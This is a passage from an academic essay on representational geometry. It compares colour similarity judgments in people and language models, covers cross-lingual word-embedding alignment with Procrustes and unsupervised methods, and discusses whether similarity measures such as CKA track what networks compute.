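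That seems plausible, but many networks trained with names or captions also stayed at chance when the researchers kept the best-fitting table. Most of them reached about 10% only when the researchers instead picked the table with the highest matching rate out of 500 attempts, which requires the labels that the method was supposed to do without. The researchers sensibly compared these rates with the best of 500 random tables, but a search that follows the distances produces tables that are less random than those.

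### Colour in people and in language models

Colour is the hard case for using human similarity judgments as the standard, because two views of content disagree about what a match would show. If the relations among representations determine their content, a match between a network's colour similarities and human judgments should be strong evidence that the network represents colours, since there seems to be little to a colour beyond how it looks and which other colours it resembles. If content requires contact with the thing represented, the same match should be weak evidence when the network was trained only on text, because it has had no contact with colours.

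Kawakita and colleagues first drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and aligned the groups' matrices without labels, repeating this 20 times. On average, 51% of the colours matched, against 1.1% by chance. Groups of colour-blind people matched one another at 57%. Between typical and colour-blind groups, the rate was only 3.8%, even though the matrices in one such comparison correlated at 0.66. The two kinds of matrix are broadly alike, but the alignment probably failed because reddish and greenish colours lie close together for colour-blind people.

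Language models have since produced similar arrangements. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared three models' arrangements of 18 colour words with CIELAB, a colour space whose distances roughly follow perceived differences. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were at most 0.33. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) asked OpenAI's models to rate the similarity of pairs. With 14 colours, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 when the prompt gave hex codes, the six-character codes web pages use for colours. The correlation was 0.79 with colour names, 0.77 with pictures of the colours, and 0.53 with only the words that other people associated with each colour.

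The human ratings for colour came from an old and well-known study, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them. Marjieh and colleagues also collected new ratings for musical pitch, which GPT-4 can't have been trained on. Its ratings correlated with these at 0.92, close to the 0.95 reliability of the human ratings. Memorisation of the published tables is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the agreement.

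*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) applied label-free matching to the 93 colours, using the average similarity judgments of all 426 people with typical colour vision as the standard.

| Compared with typical vision | Rank correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
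| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's 91.4% doesn't mean that it is closer to people than people are to one another. The 51% came from groups of 128 people, with fewer than five ratings per pair on average. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, and pooling 426 people removes much of that noise.

CIELAB's low matching rate may also be a little unfair, because the alignment depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. GPT-4 rated colours on the same scale as people, which stops at "very different", whereas CIELAB distances keep growing after two colours already look entirely unalike. For this reason, Abdou and colleagues put CIELAB distances through a formula that levels off, and the alignment study could have done the same. The shared scale can't fully explain GPT-4's better match, though, because GPT-3.5 and the colour-blind people used it too and matched poorly.

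GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, so it is harder to say how much of this came from text alone. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images mattered much, because GPT-4 improved on the average of the other models by about as much for pitch (0.16), where images would not help, as for colour (0.15).

### Ratings and internal states

A model could work out a similarity rating for two colours when asked, without keeping similar colours close together in its activation space. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* leaves open whether GPT-4 keeps them close together, because outsiders had no access to its activations.

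With open models, researchers can examine the activations directly. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gave five text-only models people's descriptions of colours and compared the activations with CIELAB. In samples of 122 colours, CKA peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, mostly in the earliest layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. The peak was 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", and 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions like "dull teal". *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) used hex codes and found a clear colour wheel in intermediate layers that faded in later ones.

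Loyola and colleagues also argue that the arrangement matters to what the models can do, since a classifier could sort warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy from one model's sixth layer. The evidence for a link is weak, because only 12.5% of their 120 correlations between alignment and classifier accuracy were significant, and 5% would be expected by chance. In the samples of 122, that model's alignment also peaked before its first layer, not at the sixth. And a classifier's success shows only that the layer contains the information, as Ritchie and colleagues would point out.

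### What the colour match implies

Marjieh and colleagues treat the agreement as a lower bound on how much people put into writing about what they perceive, and they compare the models with people blind from birth, who can know a great deal about colours. On Churchland's theory, one could even credit a text-only model with something close to our concept of red, as long as red has the right neighbours. Loyola and colleagues, by contrast, think that text-only models learn the geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, a study of about 4,442 words, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models without sensory input fell short on the sensory and movement-related features of concepts.

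Part of this dispute is about which evidence to count. Ratings from GPT-4 and activations in much smaller models measure different things, and both could be right. Resolving that would still leave the question of what connects an arrangement to colours. Kawakita and colleagues hold that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they do not conclude from a match that language models experience colour.

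The same caution applies to content, because label-free matching, like Churchland's procedure, could match musical notes with pictures. A rate of 91% is still excellent evidence of a common source, and here we know the source, since people who could see colours wrote the text. Laakso and Cottrell's sequential networks, whose inputs carried no information about light, raised the question of whether such a source is enough to make a model's states about colours. The case is stronger for GPT-4 than for a text-only model, because GPT-4 can rate coloured squares as well as colour words, and its ratings of the two agree with people's about equally well.

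Colour may also be an unusually favourable case. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions, and found that the two matched for broad categories but not for individual items. If people's descriptions leave out that much about materials, a model that learns from words is unlikely to recover it.

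### Order and context

A dissimilarity matrix has one number for each pair, whichever item comes first. People's judgments don't always work like that. In 1977, Amos Tversky asked 69 people to choose between the phrases "North Korea is similar to Red China" and "Red China is similar to North Korea". Sixty-six chose the first. On his account, people weigh what two things share against what is distinctive about each, and the distinctive features of the subject of the sentence count for more:

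*s*(*a*, *b*) = shared − *α* × (distinctive of *a*) − *β* × (distinctive of *b*), with *α* greater than *β*

Suppose people think of four features that the two countries share, one that only North Korea has, and six that only China has. With *α* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 2, while China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.2 = −1. Averaging the two gives 0.5, which matches neither judgment.

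Some methods remove the asymmetry before anyone can see it. Marjieh and colleagues' data for taste and loudness record how often people mistook one stimulus for another, and a standard formula converts these confusions into similarities:

*s*ₓᵧ = √(*p*ₓᵧ *p*ᵧₓ / *p*ₓₓ *p*ᵧᵧ)

Here *p*ₓᵧ is the probability of mistaking *x* for *y*. If people mistake *x* for *y* 20% of the time and *y* for *x* 5% of the time, the product of the two probabilities is 0.01, the same as if both were 10%.

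Tversky also noted that Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba to Russia, while Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar at all. Straight-line distances can't reproduce this if the first two similarities are strong enough, because the distance from Jamaica to Russia can't exceed the sum of the other two distances. His subjects' judgments of whether Austria is more like Sweden or Hungary changed with the other options. In the odd-one-out task, the third picture sets the context for comparing the other two, but fitting one list of numbers per object averages over these contexts. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) takes a more promising approach by letting a model's similarities vary with context.

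Human judgments are still a usable target, and for colours seen in pairs the asymmetries are probably small. But a network that matched the matrix perfectly would match a simplified version of people's judgments, and a network that reproduced their asymmetries could score lower as a result.

### Networks trained on human judgments

Researchers have begun to retrain vision models so that the distances between their representations of images match people's similarity judgments. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes one such model, AligNet, and a control, UnaligNet, that started from the same base model. The researchers picked 200 pairs of images for which the two models' distances differed most. AligNet placed the images much closer together in half of the pairs, and UnaligNet did so in the other half. New similarity ratings from people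 consistently matched AligNet better.

The retraining worked, and its effect carried over to pairs chosen to be difficult. But the match is weak evidence that the network arrived at a human-like view of objects by itself, because it was trained on human judgments. Networks that never saw such judgments provide a better test. According to *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), even very coarse training goals can produce human-like arrangements. In that study, each network's layer was chosen on one set of pictures and scored on another, which avoids the best-layer inflation that Gröger and colleagues corrected for.

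The comparison can also become circular in less obvious ways. The 66 numbers for each THINGS object came from a single photograph, so they may not fit a different photograph in a later experiment, such as one of a green apple instead of a red one. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* therefore used a CLIP network to estimate the numbers for every other photograph. Scoring CLIP against those estimates would partly compare it with itself. In *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could replace the human raters altogether, which would save a lot of money but make circularity a general problem.

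Retraining does, however, change what a network's distances could be about. In Edelman's model, the distance between the sheep and the llama was only a relation between two states. AligNet's training adjusted its distances until they predicted which pictures people find alike. On an account like Shea's, which considers training and use, this is a reason to say the distances represent something. They would represent human judgments of similarity. If two photographs lie close together in AligNet but people find them quite unlike, the distance misrepresents people's judgments, however much the things in the photographs have in common.

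## Word embeddings across languages

AligNet's distances match people's similarity judgments because researchers trained it to match them. Models that learn only from ordinary text are not trained on such judgments, yet the arrangements of words they learn for different languages are often similar enough for a computer to translate words between the languages.

A *word embedding* is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a model assigns to a word. In the common *skip-gram* method, a small network adjusts these numbers to help predict the words that appear nearby. "School" and "university" have similar neighbours in text, so their embeddings end up close together. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram in effect compresses a table of PMI values, the measure of co-occurrence that Huh and colleagues used for their idealised world. Distances between word embeddings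 therefore summarise which words people write near one another.

### A map learned from a small dictionary

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the embeddings of some numbers and animals in English and Spanish. When they rotated the plots by hand, the two arrangements looked alike. They then took the 5,000 most frequent English words, got Spanish translations from Google Translate, and looked for a table of weights **W** that would bring each English vector **x** close to the vector **z** of its translation, by minimising

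Σ |**Wx** − **z**|²

They translated a new word by multiplying its vector by **W** and choosing the Spanish word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. With models trained on billions of words of news, the first choice was right for 53% of the test words that the vocabularies covered, and the right word was among the first five for 75%. They had removed every word with a capital letter, so names could not have raised these scores.

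This is not yet evidence that the distances match, because a general table of weights can stretch a space as well as rotate it, and the best maps in some of the experiments went from 800 dimensions to 200. In 2015 Chao Xing and colleagues restricted the map to rotations and reflections, and the translations improved. Rotations and reflections leave every distance unchanged, so they can fit one language's words onto another's only if the distances in the two languages were already similar.

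### The Procrustes solution

Finding the best rotation or reflection is called the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*. Let the columns of **X** be the English vectors in the dictionary and the columns of **Y** their Spanish translations, in the same order. The problem is to minimise

‖**WX** − **Y**‖², where **W**ᵀ**W** = **I**

The condition on the right keeps **W** from changing any lengths. When we expand the square, the only part that depends on **W** is therefore the sum of the dot products between each rotated English vector and its translation, and the best **W** makes this sum as large as possible. To find it, we compute **YX**ᵀ and factor it by singular value decomposition:

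**YX**ᵀ = **UΣV**ᵀ

**U** and **V** are rotations or reflections, and **Σ** only stretches along the axes. The sum of dot products then equals the sum of the stretching factors, each multiplied by a number that can't exceed 1. All of these numbers reach 1 when

**W** = **UV**ᵀ

The solution keeps the turning in **YX**ᵀ and discards the stretching.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the dictionary has two entries. *Cat* is at (2, 0) and *gato* at (0, 3), while *dog* is at (0, 1) and *perro* at (−1, 0). Then **YX**ᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (6, 0). Its stretching factors are 6 and 1, and setting both to 1 gives a **W** with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter-turn anticlockwise. This rotation moves *dog* exactly to *perro*, and *cat* to (0, 2), which is in the same direction as *gato* but closer to the origin. It moves a new word, *horse*, from (1, 2) to (−2, 1). If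 *caballo* is at (−2, 1.1) and *pez* ("fish") is at (1, 2), the nearest Spanish word is *caballo*, the correct translation. Without the rotation, it would be *pez*.

### Translation without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found a rotation without any dictionary:

1. Train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell rotated English vectors from Spanish ones, and at the same time adjust **W** to make the discriminator fail.
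2. Among the frequent words, find pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours after the rotation. Treat these pairs as a dictionary and solve the Procrustes problem for them.
3. Translate each word with a score that corrects for *hubs*, words that lie close to a great many others.

The corrected score for a rotated English vector **Wx** and a Spanish vector **y** is

2 cos(**Wx**, **y**) − *r*(**Wx**) − *r*(**y**)

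where *r* is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a word's cosine is 0.80 with a hub whose *r* is 0.75, and 0.78 with a more isolated word whose *r* is 0.55. Leaving out *r*(**Wx**), which is the same for both, the scores are 0.85 and 1.01, so the isolated word wins.

The table shows how often the first choice was right, out of 200,000 candidate words.

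| From English to | With a 5,000-word dictionary | With no dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 28.2% |

This accuracy is far above chance, so the arrangement of the words alone contains enough information to match most frequent Spanish words to their English translations. But all these embeddings came from Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same subjects. For English and Italian, the method without a dictionary got 45.1% right with embeddings from general web text and 66.2% with embeddings from Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues also changed the embedding method between these tests, but they attribute most of the gain to the different text.

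### Distant languages and mismatched texts

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same method on more languages and compared it with a rotation learned from words spelled the same in both languages of a pair.

| From English to | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
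| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

The zeros for Finnish came from a search that failed to find an existing match between the arrangements of Finnish and English words. The right-hand column shows that the arrangements matched well enough for a rotation to translate more than a quarter of the Finnish test words. In about one run in ten, the method without a dictionary did as well for Finnish, Estonian and Greek as for Turkish. Better searches have since helped. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, reached between 13.64% and 55.53% on Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a method that succeeds even with English and Finnish by first comparing the sorted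 similarities of words in each language.

The method also failed for two reasons unrelated to the distance between languages. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish embeddings on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. The method worked when both languages' texts came from the same source, but accuracy was close to zero when they came from different ones. Accuracy also fell to almost zero when the English embeddings came from skip-gram and the Spanish ones from CBOW, a related method that predicts a word from its neighbours. The CBOW embeddings weren't simply bad, since they did about as well as skip-gram embeddings on tests of similarity between Spanish words. The choice of training method doesn't change what Spanish words mean, so a failure to align two spaces is poor evidence that their words differ in meaning.

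### Differences between languages and differences in training

The remaining mismatch could come from the languages themselves or from how researchers train the embeddings. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) used the same collection of translated sentences to compare training each language separately, then rotating one space onto the other, with training both together, so that each word helped to predict the neighbours of its translation as well as its own. For Finnish and English, 85.2% of words were translated correctly with joint training and 56.8% with separate training. The gap was much smaller for Spanish and English, at 92.4% against 89.0%.

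Ormazabal and colleagues rightly conclude that the differences between Finnish and English do not rule out a shared space. But joint training uses the word-by-word alignment of the sentences, which pushes translations together. Their result therefore shows that a model can give two languages the same arrangement, not that separately trained embeddings would share it.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, tested whether some languages' word embeddings align poorly because they had too little training. They mapped English onto Spanish and onto Basque, then removed Spanish's advantages one at a time. They scored each mapping by averaging over the test words, giving 1 when the correct translation ranked first, ½ when it ranked second, ⅓ when it ranked third, and so on.

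| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Equal size and matching topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, without word endings | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Size and topic account for only about a sixth of the gap. The last step removes much more, but mainly because the Spanish score falls, so this gives limited support to the claim that Basque is as easy to align as Spanish. With Quechua the gap almost vanished, but both scores were below 0.1, so they could not have differed much.

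In a more convincing control experiment, Vulić and colleagues mapped English embeddings onto English embeddings from a smaller sample, where every word should map to itself. Frequent words reached a perfect score only when the sample had a million sentences, and rarer words only when it had five million. Most languages' Wikipedias are smaller than that. Poor training can therefore weaken the match even between a language and itself, though for Basque some of the difference probably comes from the language.

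### Text embeddings, images and multilingual models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aligned embeddings of whole passages. They trained a translator, vec2vec, between pairs of English embedding models, using a million passages for each model and no passage for both. Like Conneau and colleagues, they used discriminators. They also trained vec2vec to recover a vector after converting it into an internal format and back, to recover it after translating it into the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities among passages. Given 8,192 new passages, vec2vec picked the right one between 82% and 100% of the time.

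Six of the twenty pairings were easy because those models were all derived from the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched at 99% or better without translation. The other fourteen were real successes, but their accuracy depended on the text. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, it ranged from 1% to 60%. When one of the models was CLIP, it ranged from 0% to 72%, even on familiar text.

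Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got between 96% and 100% on the same twenty pairings with a nearly pure rotation, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. He groups each model's passages into about twenty clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models so that the similarities among one model's clusters best match those among the other's. He uses these pairs to compute a first Procrustes solution, which he refines. The method assumes that both sets of passages come from the same kind of text and so share themes.

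Matching images to words is a harder test because the inputs have so little in common. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged a vision model's responses to pictures in each of ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, and a language model's responses to descriptions of those categories. They then used the Gromov–Wasserstein criterion to find the pairing that best matched the distances between categories in the two models. Ten categories can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, few enough to check them all. The best vision model got 80% of the categories right on one collection of pictures and 100% on another, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

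Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added categories. They used the correct pairing to choose the larger sets, looking for categories whose distances already agreed, so those results show that well-matched sets exist, not that an arbitrary set would match. They also report that shuffling the captions lowers the match between vision and language even for networks with random weights, so part of the match exists before training.

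Pairing single pictures with captions is harder still. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports an average error of 0.154, against 0.223 for Dar's method. An error of 0.154 means that about 15% of the candidates lie closer than the right one, which is enough to find the right region of the space but not the right caption. The paper's method worked about as well for most models when the captions came from a different data set and described none of the pictures. *RankAlign* (2026), which matches categories, replaces the similarities with their ranks, so it relies on their order instead of their values.

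Multilingual models learn several languages in one network, and the choice of languages can affect how they represent a concept. *Double Trouble* (2026) examines 40 models, in which each bilingual model learned English and one of eight other languages. The second language changed where English concepts such as *wedding dress* lay relative to contrasts in meaning. These shifts remained after alignment and were larger than the differences between separate runs of English-only training. On Churchland's theory, the models have slightly different concepts of a wedding dress. Yet all of these concepts still seem to be about wedding dresses, which suggests that a concept's position in the space affects its relations to other concepts more than it affects what the concept is about.

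### What a match between languages shows

Mikolov and colleagues attribute the match between languages to concepts "grounded in the real world", such as that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. If they are right, the embeddings match because they reflect the structure of the world that speakers of all languages share.

However, the models learn only from which words appear near each other, so similar writing habits in two languages could produce the same match. Unicorns appear alongside castles and princesses in both English and Spanish stories, so *unicorn* and *unicornio* could align perfectly although unicorns don't exist. The computational linguist Antonio Valerio Miceli Barone stated the assumption in terms of use, saying that languages should match if people use them to convey "thematically similar information in similar contexts". These habits often reflect the world. For example,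 people write about cats and mice together partly because cats chase mice. In other cases, the habits come from a shared story, a translated book or an encyclopedia that editors copied from another language.

Søgaard and colleagues' results on mismatched texts help separate these explanations. Moving from parliamentary proceedings to medical documents changes the topics but not the world or the Spanish language, yet it reduced accuracy without a dictionary to almost nothing. Identically spelled words still gave a usable rotation in many of these cases, so some of the match survives a change of topic. A successful alignment is therefore strong evidence that two bodies of text have similar co-occurrence patterns, but weaker evidence that the world is responsible for the similarity. Researchers could strengthen the evidence for the world's role by aligning texts with different subjects and origins.

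Even a perfect match between two languages' embeddings may not determine which words translate each other. Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal steps around a circle in both English and Spanish. If one circle is rotated a step from the correct alignment, *Monday* pairs with *martes* ("Tuesday") instead of *lunes*, and the circles still match exactly. Counting reflections, there are fourteen perfect matches, and only one gives the correct translations. In real texts, people write differently about weekends, which removes this symmetry, but Schnaus and colleagues mention such symmetries as a limit on their method.

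### What a dictionary leaves out

Suppose archaeologists found two large archives in two unknown scripts and aligned them without error. They would know that sign 17 in one script translates sign 302 in the other, but not whether either sign means barley or tax. The Rosetta Stone solved this problem for Egyptian because scholars could already read the Greek on it.

Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one. A program that reconstructs text from the known model's vectors then recovered some information from as many as 80% of a set of company emails. The alignment revealed what any of the emails were about only because researchers could feed sentences of their choice to the known model.

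Two words can also be correct translations of each other without having the same content. Vulić and colleagues mention the Spanish *dedo*, which covers both fingers and toes. A dictionary rightly gives *dedo* for *finger*, but a toe is a *dedo* and not a finger. Such cases are fairly rare. Whether a dictionary entry is correct depends on how English and Spanish speakers use the words. Mikolov and colleagues had to take their answers from Google Translate, because the two sets of vectors contained nothing that could determine whether a translation was right.

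A match with images tells a researcher which pictures go with which word. But even this match can't be what gives the language model's vectors their content, because the vectors were the same before Schnaus and colleagues matched them with anything. The match could contribute to the content of a larger system that used it. Schnaus and colleagues built a simple system of this kind, which sorts unlabelled photographs into clusters, matches the clusters to words by comparing the distances among clusters with those among words, and labels each photograph with its cluster's word. At best, it labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly. When it labels a photograph of a cat "dog", it makes a mistake about that photograph, because it is meant to name what the photograph shows.

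## Representational geometry as an explanation without content

Schnaus and colleagues' program can be wrong about a photograph because it is meant to name what the photograph shows. Many researchers who measure similarity structure do not need content of that kind. They want to know what a brain region or network layer makes possible for later stages, and they may be able to learn this from the arrangement of its states, whatever those states are about.

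Kriegeskorte and Kievit's *Representational geometry* calls this arrangement an "intermediate level of description". It leaves out some detail about single neurons, since the distance between two patterns can be the same whether a few neurons respond very differently or many respond slightly differently. But it covers more than a classifier's accuracy, which concerns one distinction at a time.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that geometry captures both the information in a region's activity and its format. The format matters because the retina already has all the visual information available to the brain, and later regions only make it more usable. They call a property *explicitly represented* if downstream neurons can read it out immediately, for instance with a weighted sum of activities. By this definition, an object's category is implicit in the retina and explicit in inferior temporal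 cortex.

### What a linear readout can do

Suppose a layer of two units responds to four items with the patterns *a* = (−1, 1), *b* = (−1, −1), *c* = (1, 1) and *d* = (1, −1), which are the corners of a square. A later neuron fires if a weighted sum of the two activities exceeds a threshold. The table lists the three ways to divide the items into two pairs and, for each, whether such a neuron could fire for one pair but not the other.

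| Division | Average squared distance between pairs | Squared distance within each pair | Distance between midpoints | Can one neuron do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* | 6 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| *a*, *c* and *b*, *d* | 6 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| *a*, *d* and *b*, *c* | 4 | 8 | 0 | no |

The squared distance between the midpoints of two pairs of items is the average squared distance between items in different pairs minus half the average squared distance within the pairs. If the midpoints coincide, any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average over both pairs, so it can't be above a threshold for both members of one pair and below it for both members of the other. The calculation uses only distances, so the result is the same whether the items are animals, musical notes or days of the week.

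Distances also determine how reliable a readout can be. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, explain that if every neuron's activity varies randomly and independently by the same amount, the best linear readout's accuracy on two items depends only on the distance between their patterns. With a standard deviation of 1, the readout is right about 84% of the time for items 2 apart and 98% of the time for items 4 apart. Moving *c* and *d* two steps to the right would therefore make them easier to separate from *a* and *b*, but it would not help separate *a* and *c* from *b* and *d*. Real neurons vary more when they fire faster, and their variations are correlated, so researchers first transform the recordings to make these assumptions roughly true.

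Whether a property is explicit also depends on which readouts we allow. Kriegeskorte and Kievit accept a *radial basis function* too, a unit whose response depends on how close a pattern is to a stored one. If one class of items lies inside a ring formed by another, no weighted sum can separate them, but one such unit can. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that calling information explicit still tacitly assumes that downstream neurons use it, an assumption Ritchie and colleagues questioned for decoding. A real neuron may also receive input from only part of the population.

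### Three views of content

Explanations like this one don't seem to need representation in the philosopher's sense. Roskies notes that in phrases like "representational space" and "representational geometry", "representational" is a technical term from mathematics, so a point in such a space need not be a representation in the sense that matters to psychology. Kriegeskorte and Kievit do write about the content of activity patterns, but they say that if we could predict every neuron's response along with behaviour, we might need neither representational geometry nor the concept of representation.

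Researchers seem unsure about the concept of representation. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) reports a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who read about brain responses to stimuli such as faces and houses and rated six ways of describing those responses. They were uncertain which responses involved representation, and they preferred causal descriptions, such as saying that a brain area responds to faces.

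The philosopher Frances Egan's account of content suits this practice. On her view, a computational theory explains a capacity by specifying the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. A statement such as "this state represents a face" is a gloss that theorists add to connect the computation with the capacity. In the example of the square, the weighted sum would be the explanation, and calling one pair "faces" and the other "houses" would be the gloss.

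Egan's view fits Gessell and colleagues' cow example, in which the same pattern was an error for a researcher interested in living things but not for one interested in size. The view is less convincing when the outcome matters to the system itself. A bird that flees from a harmless shadow has wasted energy whatever question a theorist is asking. Egan could say that the bird failed without saying that its brain state was false. But because this failure doesn't depend on the theorist's interests, it is a natural starting point for a theory in which content doesn't depend on them either.

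Kieval explains RSA in terms of mechanisms instead of content. He regards the clusters in a dissimilarity matrix as idealised descriptions of *causal patterns*, regularities that we can track over time and use to predict better than chance. For example, someone watching two chess programs play could in principle predict the next position from every pixel on the screen, but could predict it nearly as well, with far less work, by thinking in terms of knights and rooks. On this view, RSA tests whether a model and a brain region share a causal pattern. If they do, researchers can experiment on the model and draw conclusions about the brain, even if the evidence doesn't settle what the states of either represent.

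Kieval's example compares 37 models with inferior temporal cortex in humans and monkeys. A network trained to classify objects reproduced the cortex's clusters better than models that imitated the structure of the visual system. He accepts that researchers' choices affect which pattern they find. In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' human data for their 92 photographs, the separation between faces and bodies was clear in the most responsive voxels but almost disappeared when the analysis included 10,000 voxels. Kieval thinks such choices are legitimate if there are good theoretical reasons for them.

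Kieval moves from a shared pattern to conclusions about a mechanism by relying on the idea that systems facing similar tasks tend to develop the same causal patterns. This step is harder to defend, because Dujmović and colleagues' networks that classified images by a single pixel would have passed the same test.

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen retain the notion of content, but hold that a pattern represents something only if downstream neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour, which researchers can test by manipulating the activity. On this view, the geometry limits what later stages could easily read from a pattern, and what they do read helps to determine its content. Geometry by itself therefore describes what information is available to later stages, much like Roskies's provisional representations.

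### The same function with different geometries

If geometry explains what a system does, systems that do the same thing should have similar geometries. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) tested this mathematically by working out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task. Such a network multiplies its input by one table of weights to produce hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second table to produce the output. If the first table stretches the hidden activations, the second can undo the stretching. The hidden layer can also carry features of the input that don't matter for the task, provided the second table cancels them out.

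A network can solve the same task with very different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues gave a network the task of learning where each item belonged in a hierarchy, and found weights that solved it perfectly while arranging the items' hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits and adjusted its responses to 1,024 images until the responses together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

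They also let networks drift at random among equally good solutions. RSA correlations between networks with this much freedom fluctuated unpredictably, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, changed a network's CKA scores without changing its behaviour much. They took a network that classified small photographs with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the scores between all the layers and 85.4% after they lowered them. They also made the chart of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

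In the network whose scores they had raised, some images from one category had moved far from all the others. A similar move in the square, shifting *c* and *d* two steps to the right, gives a CKA of 0.86 between the old and new patterns. Moving them further brings CKA towards 0.71, although the original threshold still separates *c* and *d* from *a* and *b* in both cases.

The drop can be much larger in more dimensions. Davari and colleagues generated two clouds of 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions and moved one away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, and its limit under their formula is about 0.11. When they moved one category of images in the last hidden layer of a real network, CKA fell almost to zero, even though a single linear classifier classified both versions with over 90% accuracy.

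The change in geometry can still matter. In the square, moving *c* and *d* makes the readout more reliable when the units are noisy, which a test without noise would miss. Davari and colleagues made these changes on purpose, and they say that some of them may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several other measures alongside CKA.

### Similarity scores and measured performance

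Other researchers have examined how well similarity scores track differences in performance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested several similarity measures against the accuracy of classifiers trained on a network's layers. CKA did poorly in tests that compared layers at different depths or deleted some of a layer's principal components, while Procrustes distance consistently did well. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that few studies have examined the connection between similar representations and similar behaviour.

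Shkolnikov (2026) compared CKA with readout accuracy in eight vision models that nobody had altered to change their CKA scores. He trained linear readouts to estimate from each model's activations how far the fingers in a photograph of a hand were bent. Across the 28 pairs of models, CKA had almost no correlation with the difference in readout accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.03, p = 0.88). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.41, but the shares of the variation in joint angles that their readouts explained differed by just 0.008. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88, and their shares differed by 0.033.

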